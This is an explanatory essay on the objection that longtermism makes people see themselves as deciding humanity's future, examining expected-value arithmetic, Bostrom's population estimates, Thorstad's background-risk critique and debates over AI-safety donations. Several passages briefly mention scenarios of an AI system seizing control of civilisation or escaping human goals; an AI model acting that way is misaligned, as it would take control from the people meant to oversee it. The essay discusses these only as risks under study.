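# Does longtermism encourage people to see themselves as deciding humanity's future? The objection and the replies

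## What longtermism claims and what the objection says

Longtermism is the view that people alive today should treat improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. "Long-term" here means thousands or even millions of years. Philosophers at Oxford did much to develop the view, and it spread mostly through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many longtermists are effective altruists, but an effective altruist can focus entirely on a present-day problem such as malaria. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, recalled in an interview for Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022) that he started out by giving more than a tenth of his income to global health charities.

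One objection to longtermism is that it inflates people's sense of their own importance. Critics argue that people who multiply small chances of affecting the future by vast future populations come to see themselves as decisive in history, and then excuse conduct in the present that they could not otherwise defend.

### A key priority, or the key priority

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 and at first gave it a stronger meaning than it has now, that the most important thing about the value of our actions is their effect on the very long run. *'Longtermism'* (2019) argued for keeping the bare word for a milder idea and calling the original one strong longtermism. MacAskill's reasons were partly tactical. He guessed that most people would find the milder idea attractive, whereas even proponents of the stronger one found it unintuitive. But MacAskill, the best-known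 defender of longtermism, also already shared some of the critics' worry. When he tried to think of other philosophies that put one thing above everything else, he thought of totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to emulate.

Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions today, effects on the far future matter most. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill define it more exactly in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). In those decisions, they claim, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good there than in the near future. They suggest a hundred years as the border between near and far. They mean decisions about how to spend money that could go to any cause, and about which career to choose. They accept that mosquito nets, which save a life for roughly $4,000, do considerable good,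 but they think people can do far more good by improving the far future. They also distinguish claims about which options are best from claims about what a person ought to do, which critics tend to merge.

In his popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill bases the milder view on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. Michael Plant pointed out in his review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), that these premises do not imply that helping future people is a key moral priority. Philosophers also count, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. To put future people ahead of other worthy groups, a longtermist needs some way of comparing how much good each use of money or time would do.

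Plant also doubts the first premise. People on another continent exist whatever we do, while almost all far-future people are hypothetical, and many philosophers deny that bringing a happy person into existence has any value. Greaves and MacAskill reply that part of their case survives this objection. They argue that if an AI system seized control of civilisation, there could be a huge population afterwards whatever we did, and the question would be how well those beings lived. A reader who still rejects the premise can reject the argument without making any claim about anyone's ego.

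### Expected value

Greaves and MacAskill compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose you can either rescue one person for certain or take a 1% chance of rescuing 1,000. The certain rescue has an expected value of 1 life, and the gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. By this rule the gamble is ten times better, although 99 times in 100 it saves nobody. One reason to accept this rule is that if you faced the same choice every day for years, the gambles would almost certainly save more people.

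The trouble starts as the chance shrinks and the prize grows. Greaves and MacAskill supply the awkward case themselves: save a thousand people for sure, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a one with eighteen zeros). The long shot wins by a factor of a thousand in expected value, and whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Decision theorists use the word fanaticism for preferring a tiny chance of an enough larger good to any certain, modest good. Greaves and MacAskill grant that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, and they list fanaticism among the weakest points of their own case. (They tentatively conclude that the case survives, partly because the known ways of avoiding fanaticism have ugly consequences too.)

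Estimates of the future tend towards this shape because a small chance of a vast population raises the expected number of people far more than a large chance of no future people lowers it. Suppose someone assumes there will be 10 billion people per century for one million years. If she then gives 50% credence (the probability she assigns to a claim) to there being no future people at all, her expected number halves. If she instead gives 1% credence to a trillion people per century for 100 million years, it rises about a hundredfold. The largest scenario she doesn't rule out accounts for most of the expected number, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom's enormous population figures can matter even to a person who finds them far-fetched.

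But large stakes do not guarantee a large expected value. If the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows, astronomical outcomes add almost nothing to the expected value. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad gives the example of an action whose long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and the chance of an astronomical one is negligible. Thorstad does not claim that every action fits a bell curve, and he allows that long-run effects may well dominate in the case of the $70 million American survey that mapped about 95% of the largest near-Earth asteroids, but he argues that few decisions resemble it.

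### Three charges, and how critics chain them

The complaint about what longtermism does to people has three parts.

The arithmetic objection is that vast numbers can justify almost any choice, because there is always a future large enough to outweigh any competing concern. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes this pattern in the case of superintelligent AI that escapes human goals, a possibility so grave that it "dwarfs the significance of all other problems".

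The self-importance charge is that longtermism leads people to imagine themselves deciding humanity's future. Plant puts it most sharply, saying that longtermism "looks dangerously like altruism for megalomaniacs".

The license charge is that longtermism excuses neglect, harm or the seizing of power in the present. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) makes an extreme version of this charge against utilitarians at AI companies, who he thinks might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

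Critics rarely stop at one. The technology executive Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a few revolutionaries who were supposed to see further ahead than everyone else and to have "a special right to force others into compliance". Written out as a train of thought, the chain goes roughly like this:

1. So many future lives are at stake that a tiny change in their prospects outweighs anything happening now.
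2. I am one of the few people who see this and can act on it.
3. So the rules that bind other people should not stop me.

Neither step follows from the one before. Step 1 is not about who has influence, so step 2 needs a separate factual claim about this moment and this person. The arithmetic even counts against seeing oneself as decisive. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of well-aimed spending has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which gives a $10,000 donation about one chance in ten billion. A donor who accepted that number would think her gift worthwhile but would also be nearly certain that it changed nothing. To feel decisive, she would have to ignore the probability and think only about the possible benefit. That is an easy mistake to make, but whether longtermists make it is a psychological question.

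Step 3 needs a moral premise, which Andreas Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*. According to this principle, when enough is at stake, ordinary constraints and personal freedoms become insignificant, and one ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen rejects it. Greaves and MacAskill make a weaker claim that leaves room for side constraints, which are moral rules that nobody may break merely to produce more good.

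Some critics accept one charge but reject another, as the philosopher Kieran Setiya does in *The New Moral Mathematics*, an essay carried by The Daily Eudemon. He thinks effective altruists' habit of quantifying leads them to radical conclusions about the future, but he describes their altruism as bounded by respect for other people's rights.

### Truth, effect and excuse

Suppose a critic shows that some longtermist behaved appallingly. What follows? It depends on what the critic was trying to establish.

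The objection does very little to show that longtermism is false. Thorstad's paper disputes the truth of the strong view, but its argument doesn't depend on the character of longtermists. The relevant evidence consists of arguments about value and probability, along with anything history can show about how long the effects of human choices last.

A different critic may hold that believing in longtermism changes people for the worse. This could be true even if longtermism is correct, just as a surgeon may be right that her hospital depends on her and become harder to work with because she knows it. Longtermists' behaviour is relevant to this objection, but vivid examples can't show that longtermism caused the behaviour, because it may attract people who already want to steer history. The critic needs to compare the same people before and after they adopted the view, or compare longtermists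 with similar people who heard the arguments and weren't persuaded.

Some critics also suspect that longtermism is useful cover for self-interest. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask the reader to imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm now and might do far worse later. He fears regulation of the present harms, so he pays to raise the profile of thinkers who worry about the distant ones. Kaspersen and Wallach say they have no doubt that philosophers like MacAskill mean well, but the billionaire can exploit sincere people. Evidence for this suspicion would come from funding records, the timing of decisions and, most importantly, signs that the person would have done the same thing without the philosophy.

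The claim that longtermism influences people's decisions and the claim that it gives them an excuse are hard to reconcile when critics make both about the same person. The more a founder uses longtermism only to justify a decision already made, the less it can have caused that decision.

### When motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A chemist who craves a prize may still have measured a boiling point correctly, and others can check by measuring it again. If someone accepts longtermism because it flatters him, that doesn't affect whether its premises are true. In September 2026, the political news site Talking Points Memo dismissed the popular versions of these ideas as a mix of absurdities in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, but rightly warned readers not to conclude from this that AI is fine.

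Motive matters when readers have to take someone's judgement on trust, and longtermist calculations depend on judgement. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence guides cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and suppose that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001%, the estimated benefit would fall by a factor of 100,000, enough for mosquito nets to do more good per dollar on their most restrictive estimate of the future population. They call that combination unreasonable, and they may be right. But nobody can measure either figure, and someone who would love to be saving the world has a reason to choose higher ones, and may do so without noticing.

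The remedy is to check the estimate against those of people who lack the motive. Greaves and MacAskill do a little of this by citing two surveys. One was of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, where one would expect a selection effect because most attendees have chosen to work on such risks. Their median estimate of the danger from advanced AI was 5%. The other was of 352 AI researchers, for whom Greaves and MacAskill expect little or no such effect, and its median was also 5%. The match doesn't prove the figure right, and AI researchers have biases of their own, but it is some evidence that the wish to matter did not produce the number.

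### The people involved, and what they now worry about

Besides MacAskill, Greaves and Bostrom, the leading defenders include Toby Ord, whose 2020 book on existential risk did much to publicize the case. The critics have little in common. Alice Crary (2023) is a moral philosopher, and Hendrycks works on AI safety. Connor Williams, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Émile Torres, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), calls it "a dangerous cult", but in 2019 strongly disagreed when a colleague said it was the devil. Academic supporters and critics also engage with each other. Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which includes contributors from both sides, and a longtermist foundation helped pay for Plant's hostile review.

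Longtermists' priorities have also changed. For years they focused on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. In 2023 Crary described AI and engineered pathogens as the existential risks that longtermists thought most likely. AI has since become more prominent. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that he had come to take seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he co-wrote, rejects Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority, on the grounds that many other actions can also shape the long run.

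In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) noted that her colleagues now talked less about everybody dying and more about a few people using AI to take extreme power. MacAskill replied that he sees a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. He also reported a poll from a February 2026 summit in which AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only sixteen people answered, and he warned that they were probably not typical.

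Hutchinson then examined her own side's shift. She listed reasons that would justify it, such as AI systems understanding human goals better than many had expected, and separately listed influences that might have caused it without justifying it. One was that potential allies find a power grab easier to believe in than extinction, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise power grabs. She was inclined to move some way towards her colleagues' view, but worried that she was doing so partly for bad reasons. People using AI to seize power, the danger that topped MacAskill's small poll, is also one of the things that the license charge accuses longtermism of excusing.

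## Bostrom's calculation of what is lost if humanity dies out

The vast population figures behind the arithmetic charge come largely from two papers that Nick Bostrom wrote at Oxford. In both, he estimates how many people could live in the future, then calculates the value of a small change in the chance of reaching that future. People still argue over these papers. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* treats the earlier one as the intellectual foundation of the position it attacks.

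### Stars, computers and brains

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the energy that stars are pouring into empty space. To estimate how many lives it could support, he made three rough guesses. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom assumed that a computer matching it could run a conscious mind. That gives

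10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so Bostrom put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

Many readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom also gave an estimate that counts only biological humans. It assumes that an average star could support ten billion of them, and it still comes to more than ten trillion potential lives lost for every second that space colonization is delayed. He wrote that it mattered only that the numbers were huge.

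By this calculation, an invention that brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, but Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk mattered more than speed. Extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only the years of the delay. If the usable future is just one billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of it, and one extra percentage point of extinction risk wastes the same amount on average. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom valued a one-point cut in risk at more than 10 million years of delay. Nobody alive can change the timing of space settlement by more than years or decades, so he told utilitarians to make safety their priority "number one, two, three and four".

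Bostrom said explicitly that this holds for people who want to maximise total well-being, including that of people who might never exist. For someone who cares mainly about people who do exist, the loss from extinction would be perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom placed that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which he considered very important but not dominant. Speed also matters on this view if some people now alive might survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology.

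Two decades later, Bostrom took that thought much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposed that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligent AI cured ageing. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42. When he assumed that safety research would reduce the danger over time, waiting was often the best choice in his models, usually for a few years at most. He left the interests of future generations for later work. That infuriated Häggström, who complained in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom could publish reckless advice and then disown it as merely the result of one perspective.

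In these two papers, the astronomical number of possible future people is a reason for patience, while concern for people already alive makes a terrible gamble look acceptable. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that appealing to vast numbers always excuses recklessness.

### A millionth of a percentage point

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimated a large number of possible future lives even when counting only those on Earth. He drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a war killing everyone would be very much worse than a war killing 99% of people, because survivors could have nearly all of human history ahead of them. Parfit expected Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, that allows 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

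In Bostrom's most cautious version of the calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, is worth 100 million lives (10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives).

His boldest counts simulated minds throughout the reachable universe and arrives at 10⁵² lives. He gave that figure a mere 1% chance of being correct and imagined reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. Even this, he wrote, would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. A hundred billion times a billion is 10²⁰. But the inputs he had just listed give

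10⁵² lives × 10⁻² (the 1% chance) × 10⁻²⁰ (the cut in risk) = 10³⁰ lives.

The sentence understates Bostrom's result by a factor of ten billion. A puzzled reader raised this on a forum for effective altruists, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. One person confirmed the sum and another joked about "a minor factor of ten billion", but the first reader still found it hard to believe that nobody had caught such an obvious mistake. Vox had printed the figure unchanged in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). It then paraphrased the figure as saving 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the killing of a billion people, which turned a multiple into a difference and made the figure about a billion times smaller still.

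People could easily miss the error because it doesn't change the conclusion. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁴¹ would match saving a billion people, and Bostrom's hypothetical cut is a billion trillion times larger. The same error would be obvious in an estimate for mosquito nets, where it would raise the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $40 trillion.

A defender can fairly call this robustness. If the conclusion survives an error of ten billion, the exact number of stars in the supercluster hardly matters. But with that much slack, a badly wrong input could also go unnoticed, and the cut of 10⁻²⁰ was never an estimate. No one could tell an action that lowers existential risk by that amount from one that raises it as much. Bostrom came close to saying so himself. He wrote that one might argue that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter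 more through its side effects on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives saved. The conclusion then depends on the direction of an effect that nobody can detect. The arithmetic charge is strongest here, since a person who wants to justify a favourite project needs only to believe that it helps a tiny bit.

### The rule of thumb and the feel-good projects

From these figures Bostrom derived a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It applies when we act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it does not cover a parent looking after a child or a debtor repaying a friend. Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. Before calculating the figures, he had also said that he was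 assuming a simplified moral theory in which the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live.

Critics tend to quote Bostrom's remark, two sentences after the second limit, that altruism is too scarce to fritter away on "a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He did not name the projects, and on a charitable reading he was only making the familiar complaint that donors give to whatever makes them feel good without asking what works. But he had just compared a minuscule cut in risk with saving a billion lives, and had valued the cut a hundred billion times more highly. Almost any charity for living people would count as suboptimal by that standard, and passages like this gave Torres ample material for criticism.

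The limits count against reading maxipok as permission to do harm. Bostrom was discussing where to direct generosity, and a person who lies or steals for the sake of the far future has to ignore both of his qualifications. Still, he did not say how much weight the other moral ends should get when they conflict with maxipok. Some guidance would have helped readers, because the other ends would be weighed against 10⁵² lives.

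### What happens if the danger continues

When Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ lives by one in 100 million, he assumed that avoiding extinction once would give humanity another billion years. But humanity would also have to survive every later danger. Thorstad (2023) bases his criticism on this point in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He grants Bostrom's ethics, including the value of creating happy people, and disputes only the quantities.

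If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, a little above Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% of surviving two, about 11% of surviving ten and roughly one in 70,000 of surviving fifty. The chances of completing each future century (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on) add up to four, so the expected future is four centuries long, out of a possible ten million. At a billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is four billion, rather than Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

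Thorstad gives the general formula in *High risk, low reward*. If each century is worth *v* and carries a risk *r*, then lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *f* × *v* ÷ *r*. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's one-in-100-million reduction in risk.

| Extinction risk per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Expected future lives | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
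| None for a billion years | 100% | 10 million billion | 100 million lives |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| 1% | 90% | about 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 20% | 11% | 4 billion | 50 lives |

The comparison between safety and speed also changes. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of human existence at its present scale. Bostrom had valued the same reduction at more than 10 million years of delay.

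The last column also shows that the more dangerous the world is, the less it is worth to avert any one danger, because another will probably come along. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) contrasts this with the common assumption that frightening estimates of risk strengthen the case for action. Ord had made much the same point in his own book and was a bit annoyed that Thorstad did not credit him.

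Thorstad sorts the errors into three kinds, and the example above involves one of them, confusing cumulative risk with risk per century. Cumulative risk is the chance that extinction happens at least once over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad writes 1.6). Longtermists often put the current risk per century at 15–20%, about 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in risk per century.

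Ord objected to this in a discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He said nobody is proposing that a single intervention would lower the risk that far. Bostrom needs only some chance that the risk will fall that far for other reasons, because preventing a catastrophe now preserves that chance. Ord noted that nautiluses have existed for some 500 million years, so very low risks occur in nature. He suggested that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, though his own guess was much higher. One in a million is enough for the 10⁵² figure, which drops to a still enormous 10⁴⁶, but not for the Earth-bound figure, which drops to ten billion expected lives. The one-in-100-million cut in risk is then worth about a hundred lives.

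Ignoring background risk is a mistake that can change spending decisions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie analysed a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. On the most favourable of their three models, saving a year of life would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% per century from all sources, the cost rose to $50–200. When he also assumed that the programme would lower risk only in the current century, it rose to $250–1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities cost about $100 per year of life. With a total risk of 1% per century, though, biosecurity costs $50 or less on that model and is again cheaper than those charities, so the comparison depends heavily on the background risk one assumes.

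Bostrom based his calculation on how many people Earth could hold, rather than how many are likely to live, which is what demographers try to estimate. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now, and in most rich countries the birth rate has been below replacement level for decades. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Ord replied that extrapolating today's birth rates for millions of years is probably a worse guide than asking how many people the planet can support, and that including scenarios of permanent decline would not lower the expected value much.

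Human birth rates also have little bearing on the 10⁵² figure, because the people in it are software. Thorstad acknowledges that digital minds designed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. Anyone who cares about the total number of happy beings might then want to protect the digital ones first, even at the expense of humans. Thorstad leaves readers to judge that implication. Hendrycks accuses some people at AI companies of wanting something similar.

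### Is a one per cent chance enough?

Continuing risk weakens Bostrom's argument the most, and the obvious reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. Trying to survive makes excellent sense if the danger lasts for a weekend, but someone who faces it all year is almost certain to die and might as well enjoy the time left. The value of reducing existential risk likewise depends on how long the perilous period lasts. If it lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.01% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If it lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth a tenth of one century.

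This repair also makes the people alive now special, which Bostrom's original calculation did not. A longtermist who thinks the risk is high but still claims that the stakes are astronomical has to believe that the dangerous period of history is short and that we are living in it. That belief may well be correct, but it leaves the calculation much more open to the charge of self-importance than population figures alone do.

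Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall in risk inconclusive. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would lower the risk by a factor of thousands. Thorstad thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model is better. In the model, richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk dwindles. But the danger in it comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Some safety technology is also dangerous in itself, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could be used to push them towards it.

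Chappell (2025) replied in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a critic would have to show that an immense future is vanishingly unlikely, not just that the case for it is "inconclusive", because even a 1% credence in such a future keeps the expected stakes high.

A commenter on Thorstad's blog series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, had already tried this with numbers. The commenter assumed a 10% risk in each of ten centuries, followed by a risk of one in a million per century, and gave this scenario a credence of 5%. The commenter calculated that reducing this century's risk by one part in 100 million of its present level would be worth about 70,000 lives, but the inputs give around 19,000 (another slip that did not change the conclusion). If the risk stayed constant, the same action would be worth ten lives.

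So a modest credence in safety restores much of the value Thorstad took away, but not Bostrom's 100 million lives, and with the smaller estimate the cost matters again. Mosquito nets could save 19,000 people for about $76 million, so reducing the risk is the better buy only if it costs less than that.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) avoids such comparisons by starting from 10⁵² lives. It gives that figure a 0.01% chance, then removes two more zeros to account for Thorstad's objections. Cutting the risk by 10⁻²⁰ still yields 10²⁶ lives. The paper argues that the objections remove only "a few orders of magnitude" and leave dozens.

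Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that people were making these probabilities up. He invented a "time of carols", in which everybody spends the far future tied up and listening to Christmas songs, and said he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argued that countless stories about the far future can't be true together, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. The version of the time of perils that longtermists need requires that risk is 10–20% this century, that it falls within a few centuries, that it falls ten-thousandfold or more, and that it stays down for a million years or even a billion. He sees no reason to give this combination of claims a starting probability of 1%.

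He also warned that the move shrinks the estimate further each time longtermists use it. They use it for the time of perils, population size, doubts about decision theory and doubts about ethics. If each doubt divides the estimate by a hundred, eight of them reduce Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to a single life. It would take 26 to do the same to the larger figure. This gives longtermists a strong incentive to begin with the larger figure, which, unlike the smaller one, depends on conscious software spread across the universe.

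In the comments Chappell protested that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, using 1% as an illustration for people who find it reasonable. He thought the carols nowhere near as credible as a safe future, and he denied that Thorstad could treat his own starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument from everybody else. He is right that showing a safe future is unlikely does not show that it can be ignored. But the probability itself still needs defending, and the defences are weak. When *Extinction risk and longtermism* proposed five or ten per cent for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, a reader asked why not 0.5%, or 50%, and the answer was "Just my subjective judgement."

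The same essay gives a better reason, which is that some dangers don't recur. An asteroid can strike in any century, but humanity has to survive the invention of superintelligent AI only once. David Mathers gave another in a comment under Thorstad's post. People generally want not to die and will work to lower the risk, while nobody is working towards an eternity of carols. Bentham's Bulldog relies on advanced AI to nearly eliminate the risk of extinction for billions of years. Thorstad had set that possibility aside in *High risk, low reward* as too complicated for one paper, but his opponents probably rely on it most. A commenter told Bentham's Bulldog that the argument then depends on a technology that could kill everyone but could also, if used well, remove every other threat. People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to accept that argument.

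One commenter under Chappell's essay argued that confidence in a long future is overconfident, because it implies extremely small risks in distant centuries. He then withdrew the objection. The risk need only shrink in inverse proportion to how long humanity has lasted, to about one in a hundred in the hundredth century and one in a million in the millionth, for the expected length of the future to grow without limit as more centuries are counted. But it grows extremely slowly. If the risk is one in two this century, one in three in the next, and so on, and the sum stops after Earth's ten million centuries, the expected future is about sixteen centuries long. For the expected future on Earth to be astronomically long, the risk must fall faster or start lower.

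Ord, one of longtermism's leading defenders, thinks Bostrom made no mistake, but he suggested that Thorstad make a different objection. He wrote that the estimates may be roughly right as expected values, but that much of their size comes from the extreme tail of the distribution, from futures that will very probably never happen. He thought there was a decent case for not comparing such prospects by expected value at all, which is the worry about fanaticism again.

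## How much good a small donation is said to do

By 2015 people were applying Bostrom's arithmetic about humanity as a whole to one person's donation. The journalist Dylan Matthews heard them do so that summer at an effective altruism conference on Google's campus in California. He had written about people who took highly paid jobs to give to global health charities, and he arrived thinking of the movement as people who cared about mosquito nets and caged hens. Most of his conversations there were about AI. On the main panel, Bostrom and Elon Musk discussed an AI takeover, and several people told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

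In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews suspected these people of flattering themselves. He admitted he might be overgeneralizing, but thought "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that their subject was what the world most needed. He was right that the work was computer science. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) described the charity's specialty as "a poorly-explored set of problems in theoretical computer science".

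Ryan Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, complained that critics call people who worry about AI uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. As examples of people who had changed direction, he pointed to Bostrom, who began as a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who originally wanted to build AI and switched to making it safe. Someone who gives up his first project because he thinks it might kill everyone isn't obviously flattering himself, although he still ends up in a central role.

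### A gift of $1,000

Matthews also objected to the numbers. When he raised doubts at the conference, people conceded that the chance of reducing the danger might be minute but told him it didn't matter. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes the answer Matthews kept getting, that "infinitesimally increasing the odds" of 10⁵² future people existing would save far more lives than fighting poverty ever could.

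Matthews asked what a $1,000 gift to MIRI would be worth if 10⁵² lives were at stake. If it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, it would save an expected 10³⁵ lives. If it lowered the chance by 10⁻⁶⁵, it would save an expected ten-trillionth of a life. He had no faith that anybody could tell which figure was right. The same $1,000 spent on mosquito nets saves about a quarter of a life, so the nets save more lives in expectation only if the gift lowers the chance of extinction by less than 2.5 × 10⁻⁵³, and nobody has useful intuitions about numbers that small.

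The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that we do know which was right, because "nothing is ever 10^-66", which is how he read the smaller figure. To convey its size he told a story. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado snatches him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then blows over his face, announcing that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. It also prints the winning lottery numbers, which match his ticket, and he won the same lottery last week. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who uses Matthews's smaller figure is claiming that this story is ten times likelier than a donation averting disaster. (Alexander gave a Trump–Sanders election one chance in 10,000. Within a year Trump had won his party's nomination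 and Sanders had come second for his, so that guess was probably too low as well.)

Alexander thinks made-up numbers are still useful when any believable replacement would lead to the same conclusion. His example is a doctor who saves about four years of healthy life each year by treating patients. If she gives away 10% of a $150,000 salary, the donation can save 300. Even if the estimate for treating patients were fifty times too low, giving would still do more good. He argued that Matthews had instead started from the feeling that these charities don't achieve much, then added zeros until the arithmetic supported that conclusion.

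Alexander is right that 10⁻⁶⁶ is absurdly overconfident as the chance that a gift helps. But a donor also has to subtract the chance that it does harm. Even if both chances are one in a trillion, the difference between them could be much smaller than that, or harm could be slightly more likely, and the tornado story doesn't rule that out. Matthews had also worried about harm, because the obvious way to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might bring the disaster closer. Carey replied that there were other ways, such as rallying politicians, forecasting, and advancing safety faster than raw capability. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be overly pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems fair for well-chosen projects, but it is a judgement about the projects, and the figure of 10⁵² future people doesn't help anyone make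 it.

In April 2026 Matthews took much of his criticism back. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss the technology. Among the people he had talked to at the conference were Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who became responsible for the personality of its Claude models. Matthews now trusts their circle's predictions much more, though he still doubts some of the wilder ones. (He also now works for the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, so a suspicious reader could turn his 2015 argument against him.)

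The people he met were right that AI would matter enormously. They predicted this by extrapolating from the technology, which doesn't require multiplying anything by 10⁵². Being right about AI also doesn't show how much $1,000 given to MIRI in 2015 changed the chance of catastrophe, and eleven years later people can still only guess.

### Nets, asteroids, pandemics and AI

Greaves and MacAskill make the comparison much more carefully in the 2021 version of their paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. At $4,000 per life, $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives. They ask how many lives $100 would save if spent on preventing human extinction or something equally bad.

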